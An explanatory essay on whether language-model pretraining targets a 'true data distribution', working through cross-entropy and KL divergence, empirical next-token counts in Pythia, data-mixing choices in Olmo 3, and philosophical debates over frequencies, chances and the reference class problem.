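# Is there a true data distribution behind next-token prediction?

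## What does the next-token loss ask a model to match?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Current chatbots are built from such models. Developers assemble a very large corpus of text and, in a stage called pretraining, adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it gives a high probability to whatever comes next at each point in the corpus. Later stages train the pretrained model to follow instructions and to favour some answers over others.

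Textbooks and research papers usually describe the aim of pretraining as approximating the "true distribution" of the data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), for example, says that the model "approximates the true conditional distribution" by minimising its loss, the number that training pushes down. This claim partly describes what the computer does and partly rests on an assumption about where text comes from. The easiest way to see where the assumption enters is to build up the loss from its pieces.

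### Tokens and contexts

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used way of building the vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example using the string *abcababc*. The most common pair is *ab*, and replacing it with *d* gives *dcddc*. The most common pair is then *dc*, and replacing it with *e* gives *ede*, which shortens the string from eight symbols to three. On large collections of English text, the same procedure starts with around a hundred characters and builds a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens or more, in which most common words are single tokens. The examples below treat every word as one token.

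The model takes a context, which is the tokens before the one to be predicted, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

Probabilities for single tokens are enough to give a probability to a whole text, by the chain rule:

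p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook's illustration, "the" has probability 0.77 once "all" is in the context, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for every distribution over sequences, so it assumes nothing about language. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a distribution over whole texts determines all the next-token distributions, and that those together determine the distribution over whole texts. "The true distribution of text" and "the true next-token probabilities" therefore refer to the same object, if it exists.

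### Cross-entropy, entropy and divergence

During pretraining, the loss at each position in a file is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and 2 bits when q is 1/4, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The pretraining loss is the average over all positions.

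*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses arithmetic coding, a standard technique that turns a model's probabilities into a compression scheme. If the model gives a text probability q, the compressed text takes up at most −log₂ q + 2 bits. Roughly, then, a model with a lower loss on a file compresses that file into less space.

At a single position, the loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the token that occurs. Jurafsky and Martin write the "correct distribution" there as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Spreading probability over several tokens reduces the overall loss only because similar contexts recur with different continuations.

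Suppose "the cat" occurs four times in a corpus, followed three times by "sat" and once by "ran". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "sat" 3/4 and "ran" 1/4 has a loss of 0.415 bits on each "sat" and 2 bits on the "ran", for an average of 0.811 bits, which is the lowest any prediction can achieve. Changing the probabilities to 9/10 for "sat" and 1/10 for "ran" reduces the loss on each "sat" but raises the average to 0.944 bits, because the loss on "ran" rises to 3.32 bits. A model that puts all its probability on "sat" has an infinite loss when "ran" occurs.

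Three definitions make this general. Let p be a distribution over next tokens and q the model's prediction. The cross-entropy is the average cost of predicting with q when tokens occur in the proportions p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

The entropy is the cost when the prediction is p itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

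To connect them, write log q(x) as log p(x) − log [p(x) / q(x)], multiply by −p(x), and sum over the tokens:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p||q)

The divergence KL(p||q) is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. This follows from the inequality ln y ≤ y − 1, which is an equality only at y = 1. If we substitute q(x)/p(x) for y, multiply both sides by p(x) and sum over the tokens where p(x) > 0, the left side becomes −KL(p||q), in nats. The right side becomes the sum of q(x) minus the sum of p(x) over those tokens, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

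For "the cat", the cross-entropy of the 50/50 prediction is 1 bit, the sum of the entropy (0.811 bits) and the divergence (0.189 bits). The entropy does not depend on the model, so training can lower the cross-entropy only by reducing the divergence, which means bringing q closer to p.

The result extends from one context to whole texts. Baptista and colleagues show that the divergence between two distributions over sequences is a sum of next-token divergences, with each context weighted by how often it occurs under p. A model can therefore be badly wrong in a rare context with almost no effect on the total divergence. A real model usually won't reach zero divergence. Aboulalaâ notes that p in general lies outside the family of distributions that a given network can express, so the best the network can do is match the member of that family with the smallest divergence from p.

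This algebra holds for any p, so although it shows that minimising cross-entropy relative to p moves the model towards p, it doesn't determine what p is.

### From a file to a distribution

In the worked example p came from counting: three cases out of four. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the name "empirical next-token distribution" to ratios of this kind, and computing them requires nothing beyond the file. The usual theory of pretraining goes further. It replaces the average over the file,

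−(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ), where x₁ to x_N are the sequences in the file,

with an expectation,

−E log q(x), where x has the distribution p.

An expectation is an average over every outcome that could have occurred, weighted by its probability. The distribution p is now separate from the file, and the file is a sample from it.

Mazor and colleagues take this step in passing. They write that language models are "trained on data sampled from a distribution D" and explain D only in a parenthesis about random files selected from the Internet. They call a model δ-optimal when its cross-entropy is at most H(D) + δ, so the 50/50 prediction above would be 0.189-optimal if D gave "sat" 3/4 and "ran" 1/4. Their theorems hold for any D, so the proofs don't need to specify it, but calling an actual language model δ-optimal requires saying what D is. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025)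 write the training objective as an expectation under "a data distribution" over sequences, and they don't say what it is a distribution of either.

What licenses the step is the assumption that the sequences in the file are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every sequence comes from the same p. "Independent" means that, for someone who knew p, learning what one sequence contains would reveal nothing about the others. The assumption concerns whole sequences. Tokens inside a sequence depend on each other heavily, which is why a context helps at all. Given i.i.d. sequences, the law of large numbers applies: for any fixed model, the average loss over the file settles towards the expected loss as the file grows. A low loss on the file then becomes evidence of a low loss under p. (The evidence is weaker for a model fitted to that same file,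 which is one reason why developers also test on text that they held back.)

Baptista and colleagues are unusually explicit about i.i.d. sampling, which they list as a numbered assumption. They define a "population-level objective" as a divergence from p, then introduce the sum over the file, which people minimise in practice, as an approximation to it. They also concede that the assumption fails. Developers filter web text, remove duplicates, and change the mix of prose, code and mathematics after seeing how earlier training runs performed, so whether one document is included can depend on the others. Aboulalaâ finds a more basic problem. Developers join texts such as Wikipedia articles into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, for example, 4,096 tokens, and two blocks from the same article are not independent. A weaker condition, exchangeability, requires only that reordering the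 items does not change their joint probability.

Lecture slides by Ermon and Grover, for the course *Deep Generative Models*, state a further difficulty: "In general we do not know Pdata", their symbol for p. They conclude that we can use the loss to rank two models, but not to tell how close either is to the best possible. A model with a loss of 1 bit after "the cat" might be 0.189 bits above the lowest possible loss, or it might already be there, if p is 50/50. Statisticians are used to working with distributions they do not know. Whether p exists at all is a separate question, and the answer depends on what kind of thing p is meant to be.

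### Four candidates for the target

The word "probability" has at least three meanings. A frequency is a ratio of counts in an actual collection, such as the three in four cases where "sat" follows "the cat". A chance, if chances exist, is a probability that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The usual example is the probability that a radioactive atom decays within the next hour. A credence is a degree of belief that obeys the rules of probability, such as a reader's 70 percent confidence that the next word will be "sat".

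With these in hand, one can give the target of pretraining, the p in the formulas, four different readings.

The target could be the corpus itself. In that case p is the empirical distribution, and the probability of "sat" after "the cat" is 3/4 because "sat" follows 3/4 of the occurrences of "the cat" in the corpus. The "true distribution" is then a set of frequencies in a file the developers already have.

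The target could be a population, a specified finite body of text that contains the corpus and more. Baptista and colleagues choose this reading when they define p by "all text available on the Earth" at the present moment, on the internet or on paper. They put the training data of Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens and cite a median estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for human-written text on the web. The probabilities in this reading are also frequencies, though nobody has counted them.

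The target p could be a generating distribution, meaning a probability distribution in the world from which the text came. Liu and colleagues model text as the product of hidden concepts, such as a topic, which occur with certain probabilities and produce the context and the next token with certain probabilities. On this reading, p consists of chances, and the file might have had "ran" where it has "sat". For artificial data, such a distribution certainly exists, at least as a specification. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) train networks on strings they generate by applying a grammar's rules at random, with probabilities they set.

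Or p could be a credence, the degree of belief that a person or an idealised reasoner has about text they haven't yet seen. Two reasonable people may have different credences about the same text.

Authors often switch from one reading to another without saying so. Aboulalaâ complains that accounts of language models use the same letter P for the law of the language, the law of the corpus and the model, but his own "true law" is in one place the relative frequency of a sequence among all passages in the language and in another the distribution that generates the data. Cagnetta and Wyart describe the data distribution as a measure of how frequently combinations of tokens appear in the text, but a few lines later they say their training examples are "drawn from" it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on whether models' confidence is reliable, derives the loss from a divergence to "the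 data distribution" but concludes that the model's probabilities reflect "the empirical frequencies in the training data".

Which of two models is better can depend on whether they are compared on the corpus or on a larger population. In the corpus from the earlier example, "sat" follows "the cat" three times in four. Suppose it does so only 60 percent of the time in the population. The prediction that matches the corpus exactly, 3/4 and 1/4, then has a cross-entropy of 1.049 bits relative to the population, which is 0.049 bits worse than the 1 bit of a 50/50 prediction, even though it is 0.189 bits better relative to the corpus.

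## Is the training corpus itself the distribution?

If the target is the corpus itself, then p is the empirical next-token distribution, and each probability in it is a ratio of two counts:

p̂(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

The hat on p̂ is the usual sign for a quantity that comes from data.

### Why copying the counts gives the lowest loss

The pretraining loss is an average over positions in the corpus, and the order in which one adds up the positions makes no difference. One can therefore gather all the positions that share a context and average within each group first. Inside a group, the average loss is the cross-entropy between the count ratios and the model's prediction q, which splits into an entropy and a divergence as before. Putting the groups back together, as *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024)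 does, gives

training loss = Σ w(c) H(p̂(· | c)) + Σ w(c) KL(p̂(· | c) || q(· | c))

where c runs over the distinct contexts in the corpus and w(c) is the share of positions at which c is the context. Training can lower only the divergence term, which reaches zero when q equals the count ratios in every context that occurs. Call a model unrestricted if it can set its prediction in each context without affecting its prediction in any other. An unrestricted model reaches the lowest possible loss by copying the counts.

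Suppose the corpus has only two contexts. "The cat" appears four times, with the continuations given earlier, and "a dog" appears once, followed by "barked". The lowest possible loss is 4/5 × 0.811 + 1/5 × 0 = 0.649 bits per token. "A dog" adds nothing to the loss because a context with a single continuation has zero entropy.

Real networks are restricted, since the same parameters produce the predictions in every context. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions on at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. With 12 billion parameters and 50,000 tokens, that is about 240,000 contexts, a tiny number next to the billions in a corpus. (The bound is for the worst case, in which the distributions have nothing in common. Text is more regular than that.)

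Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small models can store by training them on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could hold roughly 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, which is far too little to store a copy of its corpus.

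### Contexts that occur once and contexts that never occur

Most contexts in pretraining are hundreds of tokens long, and long strings rarely repeat. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* reports that a string longer than about 20 tokens will probably recur only if it belongs to a longer duplicated passage. In a model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1 percent of positions have a context shorter than 20 tokens. At nearly all the others, the context has only one continuation in the corpus and p̂ gives it a probability of 1, so copying the counts amounts to memorising the corpus.

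New text raises a different problem, because if a context never occurs in the corpus, both counts are zero and 0/0 has no value. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how often this happens in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They searched the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers dated after its cutoff. The Pile lacked 5 percent of the two-token strings, 98 percent of the ten-token strings and essentially all of the 100-token strings. So p̂ is usually undefined by the end of a new document's first line.

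One remedy, called backing off, is to drop tokens from the start of the context until the remainder occurs in the corpus, then use the counts of the tokens that follow it. Liu, Min and colleagues (*Infini-gram*, 2024) built a search tool that does this for corpora of trillions of tokens. They tested the rule on held-out text from the Pile, after removing training documents that overlapped with the test. The rule gave the actual next token a probability above one half at 47 percent of positions, against 29 percent for a rule that always looks at the previous four tokens. At more than half of the positions, the matched string had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was correct three times out of four. In the other quarter of these cases, the rule gave the actual token a probability of zero, which made its loss infinite, so the researchers mixed the rule's predictions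 with those of a neural network before measuring the loss.

Backing off may be sensible, but it isn't part of the claim that the corpus is the distribution. The training loss contains no term for a context outside the corpus, so it gives no reason to choose this rule over any other. Two unrestricted models could both reach the minimum loss and still differ on every new document, with one producing sensible English and the other noise.

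### How closely trained models match the counts

Zachary Izzo's *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* compares p̂ with actual models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The paper uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions give each token. The distance between the 50/50 prediction for "the cat" and the counts of 3/4 and 1/4 is 0.25. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that share no possible token.

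Izzo sorted strings into bins by length (1 to 64 tokens) and number of occurrences (under ten to over a million), then drew from every bin, because a random sample of contexts would have consisted almost entirely of strings that occur once. This gave 83,963 contexts. The percentages below are shares of this sample, in which rare contexts are far less common than in ordinary text.

The distance was at most 0.0056 on 20 percent of the sample, a nearly perfect match. Many of these contexts are templates and computer code with only one usual continuation, but the match can also be close where the next token is uncertain. One fragment of markup for table footnotes occurs 5.4 million times. The counts of the tokens that follow it have an entropy of 0.52 nats, and the 12-billion-parameter model's prediction has an entropy of 0.53. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training.

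Another group of contexts had distances close to 1. In the worst-matched tenth of the sample for the 12-billion-parameter model, the median context occurred twice. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so p̂ gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it. The model's prediction was about as uncertain as an even spread over 470 tokens. That is surely a better forecast of how someone else would continue the phrase, although it has a higher loss on the corpus.

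Izzo mostly attributes such mismatches to estimation error in the counts, because one or two cases are too few. This explanation assumes that the corpus is not the target distribution. If it were, a count of one out of one would be exact and the model would be wrong. The count can be a poor estimate only if it estimates something beyond the corpus, such as the frequencies in a population or the probabilities of a generating distribution.

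Small counts can't fully explain the mismatch, however. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, Izzo found that the 12-billion-parameter model matched the counts less well when the continuations were more varied. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to +1, was +0.81 between the entropy of the counts and the model's distance from them. After a fragment of Java code that ends in "private String", which occurs 14,151 times with many different variable names, the distance was 0.79. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, longer ones matched better, with a correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. Izzo suspects that the architecture is responsible, and that a longer input lets the network express more distributions. Another reason may be that a short string is seldom the model's entire context during training. Usually hundreds of other tokens come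 before it and narrow down what follows.

That possibility is related to the result that fits the corpus reading least well. Pythia's developers cut the Pile into windows, and the training loss covered only predictions whose context ran from the start of a window to some point inside it. Strictly, then, the distribution that minimises the loss comes from counting only the strings that begin a window. Izzo also calculated these window-initial counts, for a separate sample of 56,052 contexts. The models' predictions were consistently closer to the ordinary counts, which include every position in the corpus, than to the window-initial counts.

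Part of the explanation is that the ordinary counts rest on about 2,049 times as many cases and so are less erratic. Position also made little difference to the models. When Izzo counted strings that began one or 1,024 tokens into a window, the distances hardly changed. As a check, Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches of text. This model did fit the window-initial counts best, so the method can detect an effect of position. In normal training, the models apply what they learn at one position to all the others. Minimising the loss would not require an unrestricted model to do this.

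Training also involves chance, since the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Izzo compared models of the same size from different training runs. Two 70-million-parameter models differed from each other more, on average, than they differed from the counts. In the two larger sizes, the models were closer to each other than to the counts. Larger models thus seem to settle on similar predictions that differ from the empirical distribution.

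The gap doesn't seem to come from the output layer, whose width limits how much a model's predictions can vary across contexts. Izzo fitted predictions subject only to that limit, using the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and they came much closer to the counts than any of the trained models' predictions did. This test covered only the sampled contexts, far fewer than a model has to handle in training.

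These models are small and rather old. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The two largest Pythia models also started training from incorrectly specified parameters, which makes trends with size less certain. Since p̂ exists only for contexts in the corpus, the experiments don't cover new text. Olmicro, a newer model family from Ai2, comes with its training data and 1,707 intermediate versions of its models, so others could repeat the comparison on it.

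### How developers set the counts

Developers decide what the counts will be before training starts. Suppose the three cases of "the cat sat" come from three copies of the same web page. Deleting two copies as duplicates changes the probability of "sat" from 3/4 to 1/2. If the developers then include the page with "the cat ran" seven times because they judge it especially well written, the probability of "sat" falls to 1/8.

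*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Ai2 model, documents these decisions for a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages brought the number down to 9.7 billion, or about one document in 26. The team then added other sources and changed the proportions:

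| Source | Available tokens | Share | Tokens in the training mix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
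| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The team repeated code and mathematics data, so they take up more tokens in the mix than were available. It also scored each web page for quality and, within each topic, repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst.

To choose the proportions, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mix, and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. It fitted a statistical model to the results and searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average loss. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the new mix of web topics reduced the average loss compared with the natural proportions, although 13 of the 54 tasks got worse. When the team instead used benchmarks that emphasised coding, mathematics or question answering, the procedure produced a different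 mix.

Other developers mix their data differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on each source in proportion to its size, with no document repeated. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers repeat the best text and the synthetic text, and leave out large pools of medium-quality text. Ai2's *Olmix* (2026), which presents a method for choosing such mixes, states that there is "no universal formula".

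If the training corpus is itself the distribution, none of these mixes is more accurate than another, because each defines its own target. The phrase "true distribution" is then rather misleading, since it suggests that the developers found a distribution they actually made. Olmo 3's developers chose their mix by checking which one would produce a model that did well on questions outside the mix.

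### Why developers stop short of the optimum

Repeating the whole corpus doesn't change p̂, because both counts grow by the same factor, but it gives a model more opportunity to approach p̂. If the corpus were the target, more passes could only help.

In practice, repeated passes over the same text eventually make a model worse at predicting new text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on the training text kept falling, but at a fixed model size, the loss on held-out text reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger models reached that point sooner. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern in a run of 100 passes, where held-out loss was lowest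 at pass 16. Extra parameters can have a similar effect. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million after training on the same 200 million tokens.

Large pretraining runs usually avoid this region. The budget for *OPEN-1B* covered only 0.89 of a pass through each source. In a run like that, nearly every batch is new to the model when the loss is calculated, so training rewards good predictions of unseen text, and the model stays far from the memorised optimum.

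The corpus reading gives the target exact values without any assumption about where text comes from, and it correctly predicts what models do after many common strings. But a developer who stops training after ten passes accepts a higher loss on the corpus to get a lower loss on something else. Making the held-out file the target doesn't solve the problem, since matching its counts is also memorisation, the counts are undefined for contexts that don't appear in it, and nobody cares about those particular documents. The developer wants good predictions on text in general, which the counts in a file don't define. (The debate over whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is aligned with its base objective depends partly on which of these targets one takes the objective to be.) Getting from the corpus to other text requires a further premise, such as i.i.d. sampling or random selection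 from a specified finite population.

Morris and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to separate memorisation from generalisation. They define generalisation as the information a model contains about "the true data-generation process", and unintended memorisation as any further information it contains about a particular dataset. They had no difficulty with random strings, because they had set the probabilities themselves. They had no such distribution for web text, so they substituted another language model trained on more of the same text.

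## Does any process in the world generate text with definite probabilities?

People wrote the text on the web over several decades, for their own reasons, and nobody set probabilities for it. If the target of pretraining is a generating distribution, something about that writing must give every token a definite probability after every context.

Suppose the first 500 words of a blog post about a leaking kitchen tap end with "so in the end I called a", and the next word is "plumber". Those 500 words occur nowhere else. One might guess that "plumber" had a probability of 0.4, with the rest spread over "friend", "neighbour", "handyman" and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) asks what makes probability statements true or false in general, and the question here is what would make 0.4 right and 0.3 wrong.

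In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024; revised for publication in 2026), Höltgen and Williamson argue that there are no true probabilities, and therefore no distributions from which the world draws its data. They mostly discuss predictions about people, such as who will default on a loan, and they recommend giving up the idea only in social settings. We can still try their arguments on the blog post.

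### Quantum mechanics and the choice of a word

Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles, predicts only the probabilities of many events. If the world is fundamentally random, perhaps every event has a probability, including which word comes next in a blog post.

Höltgen and Williamson reply that quantum mechanics is consistent with determinism, since one version of it, Bohmian mechanics, is deterministic. They add that even if physics does involve chance, the resulting probabilities are not the ones people use. The same coin might have a quantum probability of heads above one half on one toss and below one half on the next, because of tiny differences in the surroundings. Since nobody knows the complete state of the world or could calculate with it, Höltgen and Williamson consider these probabilities irrelevant to everyday life and to machine learning.

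The physical chance of the next word can also depend on facts that are not in the text. Suppose two people typed the same 500 words of a post about a tap. One has a plumber's number on the fridge, and the other has a brother who repairs taps. The physical chance that the next word is "plumber" would be close to 1 for the first writer and close to 0 for the second. A language model has only the text, so its target would have to be an average over everyone who might have written it. If half of these people have a plumber's number, the average is about 1/2, and if a tenth do, it is about 1/10.

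Someone who believes in objective chances could try to get the weights from physics as well, by asking how probable each possible history of the world was at some earlier moment. The weights would then depend on which moment they chose. For example, a blog post about a leaking tap would have one probability just before the tap leaked and another before anyone had invented blogs.

Höltgen and Williamson also draw on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who observes that physicists have looked for hidden quantities with stable relations to each other, while people who study society mostly use quantities that interest them or are easy to measure. Cartwright thinks it takes "a lot of good arguments" to show that a probability distribution over such quantities exists. Tokens are an extreme case because byte-pair encoding picks them to shorten text, and there is no reason to expect a law of nature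 about them.

### Which population, and over what period?

A defender of the true distribution could define p without appealing to physics, as the frequencies in a whole population from which the corpus is a sample. Höltgen and Williamson object that these frequencies depend heavily on the choice of population and the length of time it covers.

They tested this with census data from the four largest US states. They trained some models to predict people's incomes using data from 2017 alone, and others using data from 2014 to 2017. Around 10 percent of the two kinds of model's predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10 percent. Both kinds were almost equally accurate overall, so accuracy could not show which was closer to the truth.

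The disagreement is weaker evidence than it may look. The four-year models had more data to learn from, and models that drew finer distinctions disagreed more, as we would also expect from two noisy estimates of a single distribution. But in another of their experiments, models trained on 2014 data became less accurate with every year that followed, which noise doesn't explain. A realist would have to accept that the distribution changed, and then specify which time it describes. Höltgen and Williamson ask why, if the distribution depends on the year, it wouldn't also depend on the day or the second.

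The choice of period may matter little for common strings, but it greatly affects the probabilities for the post about the tap. Today "plumber" follows the 500 words in one case out of one, so its probability is 1. If another site copies the post next month and changes "plumber" to "handyman", the probability drops to 1/2. Baptista and colleagues define p by all the text on Earth at the present moment, which is a different population every day.

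### Two defaults among three borrowers

Suppose a bank has data on millions of borrowers, and only three of them share a particular very high income and other favourable attributes. Two of the three defaulted. Höltgen and Williamson ask whether the "true probability" of default for such people is really 2/3, and whether the bank should therefore refuse them loans. One or two more cases could change the ratio drastically. They conclude that nobody can learn such ratios reliably, and that nobody wants to, because the purpose of learning is to find patterns that hold across many borrowers.

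Every passage of text is like this when the context is long. Suppose three copies of the tap post eventually exist, two with "plumber" and one with "handyman". The population value for "plumber" is then exactly 2/3. Knowing this number would not help anyone predict what people do when their taps leak, or the next word in any other post.

The population value may not even help predict the copies themselves. Höltgen and Williamson point out that the usual theory treats data as draws with replacement, so the same case can come up again, but past cases don't return. If the corpus contains both "plumber" copies, the only copy left to predict has "handyman". A model that had learned the population value would give "handyman" a probability of 1/3, and knowing p more accurately would not improve that prediction.

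A defender can answer that this objection applies to frequencies in small groups, and that a generating distribution is supposed to be something else, which the three borrowers or the three copies reflect only roughly. This is fair, but it gives up explaining p by counting and leaves open what p is.

### The reference class problem

One could also count how often a word appears in a larger group of similar cases. Suppose "plumber" follows "I called a" 1 percent of the time across the web, 30 percent in posts about home repairs, 60 percent in home-repair posts that mention a leak, and 5 percent among writers who have said they can't afford a tradesman. The author of the tap post might belong to all of these groups, and each gives a different probability.

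Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when we want to assign a probability to something we can classify in various ways, and the probability changes with the classification (Hájek, 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). People usually raise it against the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that versions of the other main views, including those based on physical tendencies and on degrees of belief, have the problem too.

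Hájek divides the reference class problem into a metaphysical problem, about what the probability is, and an epistemological one, about which probability to rely on. He answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that probability is always conditional, so "plumber" has a probability only given some condition. Next-token prediction already has this form, since p(plumber | these 500 words) includes a condition. But only one post fits that condition. To predict the next word usefully, a model has to treat the post as similar to other posts, and the formula doesn't specify which ones. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

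Switching from chances to credences doesn't help either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (a 2023 article) argues that, whatever we take probability to be, the real difficulty is understanding which objective considerations should constrain our credences. A reader who is 40 percent confident that the next word is "plumber" has also decided, perhaps without noticing, which earlier texts are relevant.

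In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem when one makes a great many predictions at once, as language models do, although these methods can't solve it for an individual case. Höltgen and Williamson object that this result assumes repeated draws from a distribution that already contains true probabilities, and that it fixes in advance how to describe each case. If they are right, the result can't be evidence that such a distribution exists.

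### Choices that look like discoveries

Finally, Höltgen and Williamson object to the effects of the phrase. They cite the Austrian public employment service, which used a statistical model to help allocate job training. When critics objected, the service replied that the model's predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If such chances exist, a low average error suggests that the predictions are close to them, and the choices behind the model matter less. If they don't, the people who built the model have to defend those choices on other grounds.

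The first of these choices is how to describe each case. Höltgen and Williamson reproduce an earlier result comparing models with and without a legally protected attribute of the people concerned. On three large datasets, leaving the attribute out reduced a measure of unequal outcomes between groups by 15 to 80 percent, with hardly any effect on accuracy. Each set of attributes defines its own "true" conditional distribution, so we can't choose between the sets by asking which distribution is true.

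Language model developers make the same kind of decision when they choose what to include in the context. They might put the tap post's web address and date before the text, or leave them out. If the address belongs to a plumbing company, the next word becomes much easier to guess. Developers also decide how many tokens a model can read and, as the mixing of Olmo 3's data illustrated, how much weight each source gets. Höltgen and Williamson mention the treatment of dialects as another pitfall, since the phrase "the true distribution of English" doesn't specify whose English it means.

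This argument doesn't bear on whether a generating distribution exists. The phrase could mislead people even if it referred to something.

### What a realist could mean

Höltgen and Williamson's case is compatible with several positions on which objective probabilities exist. One position identifies a probability with a long-run frequency. The simple version uses the frequency in the actual cases. Schwarz (2025) points out in *De Finetti's Gambit* that this has the absurd consequence that nobody could toss a fair coin an odd number of times, because heads could not then make up exactly half of the tosses. Some textbooks therefore use the frequency that would result if the tosses went on forever. Schwarz doubts that there is any fact about how a coin would land in infinitely many tosses. It is even harder to say what it would mean for infinitely many people to write the post about the tap.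 Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) also note in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* that adding any finite number of results to the start of an infinite sequence leaves its limit unchanged, so we can infer little from the limit about the results anyone will see.

Others hold that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a thing or situation to produce certain outcomes. A propensity can exist in a single case, just as a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. Herrmann and colleagues find this suspiciously like adding a mysterious force to physics, since a coin tossed twice in exactly the same way would seem to land the same way both times. Even if people do have propensities to choose words, these would belong to a particular writer in a particular situation, so the two writers with the same 500 words would still have different propensities.

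The philosopher David Lewis proposed an account that suits text better. On his account, the best systematic summary of everything that ever happens is the one that best combines simplicity with fit to the facts, and chances are whatever probabilities that summary contains. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, describes chance on this view as a statistical summary of actual outcomes, and adds that the view has helped make sense of probabilities outside fundamental physics.

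This "best-system" account would work well for the tap post. A summary with a separate entry for every 500-word passage would be about as long as the texts themselves. A better summary would contain general patterns about leaks, repairs and English grammar, and these might give "plumber" a probability of 0.4 even though it is the next word in the only case there is. The trade-off resembles compression, in which a program that describes a file has to be short and make the file short. But one has to decide how much simplicity to give up for a better fit, and which language to measure simplicity in. Different decisions may give different chances, and one still has to decide which texts belong to the population.

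The account also has a technical problem. Suppose a coin is only ever tossed four times, and the chance of heads is defined as the frequency of heads in those tosses, which is 1/2. If the first two tosses land heads, the other two must land tails, so the tosses are not independent, even for someone who knows the chance. The usual calculations treat them as independent. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz argues that the best-system account has the same problem, because there too the outcomes help to determine the chance. Philosophers call this the undermining problem, because the chances allow some futures that would make the chances different if they happened. Lewis proposed a repair in 1994, but Finn (2014) argues in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* that it fails because Lewis was wrong about where the problem lies.

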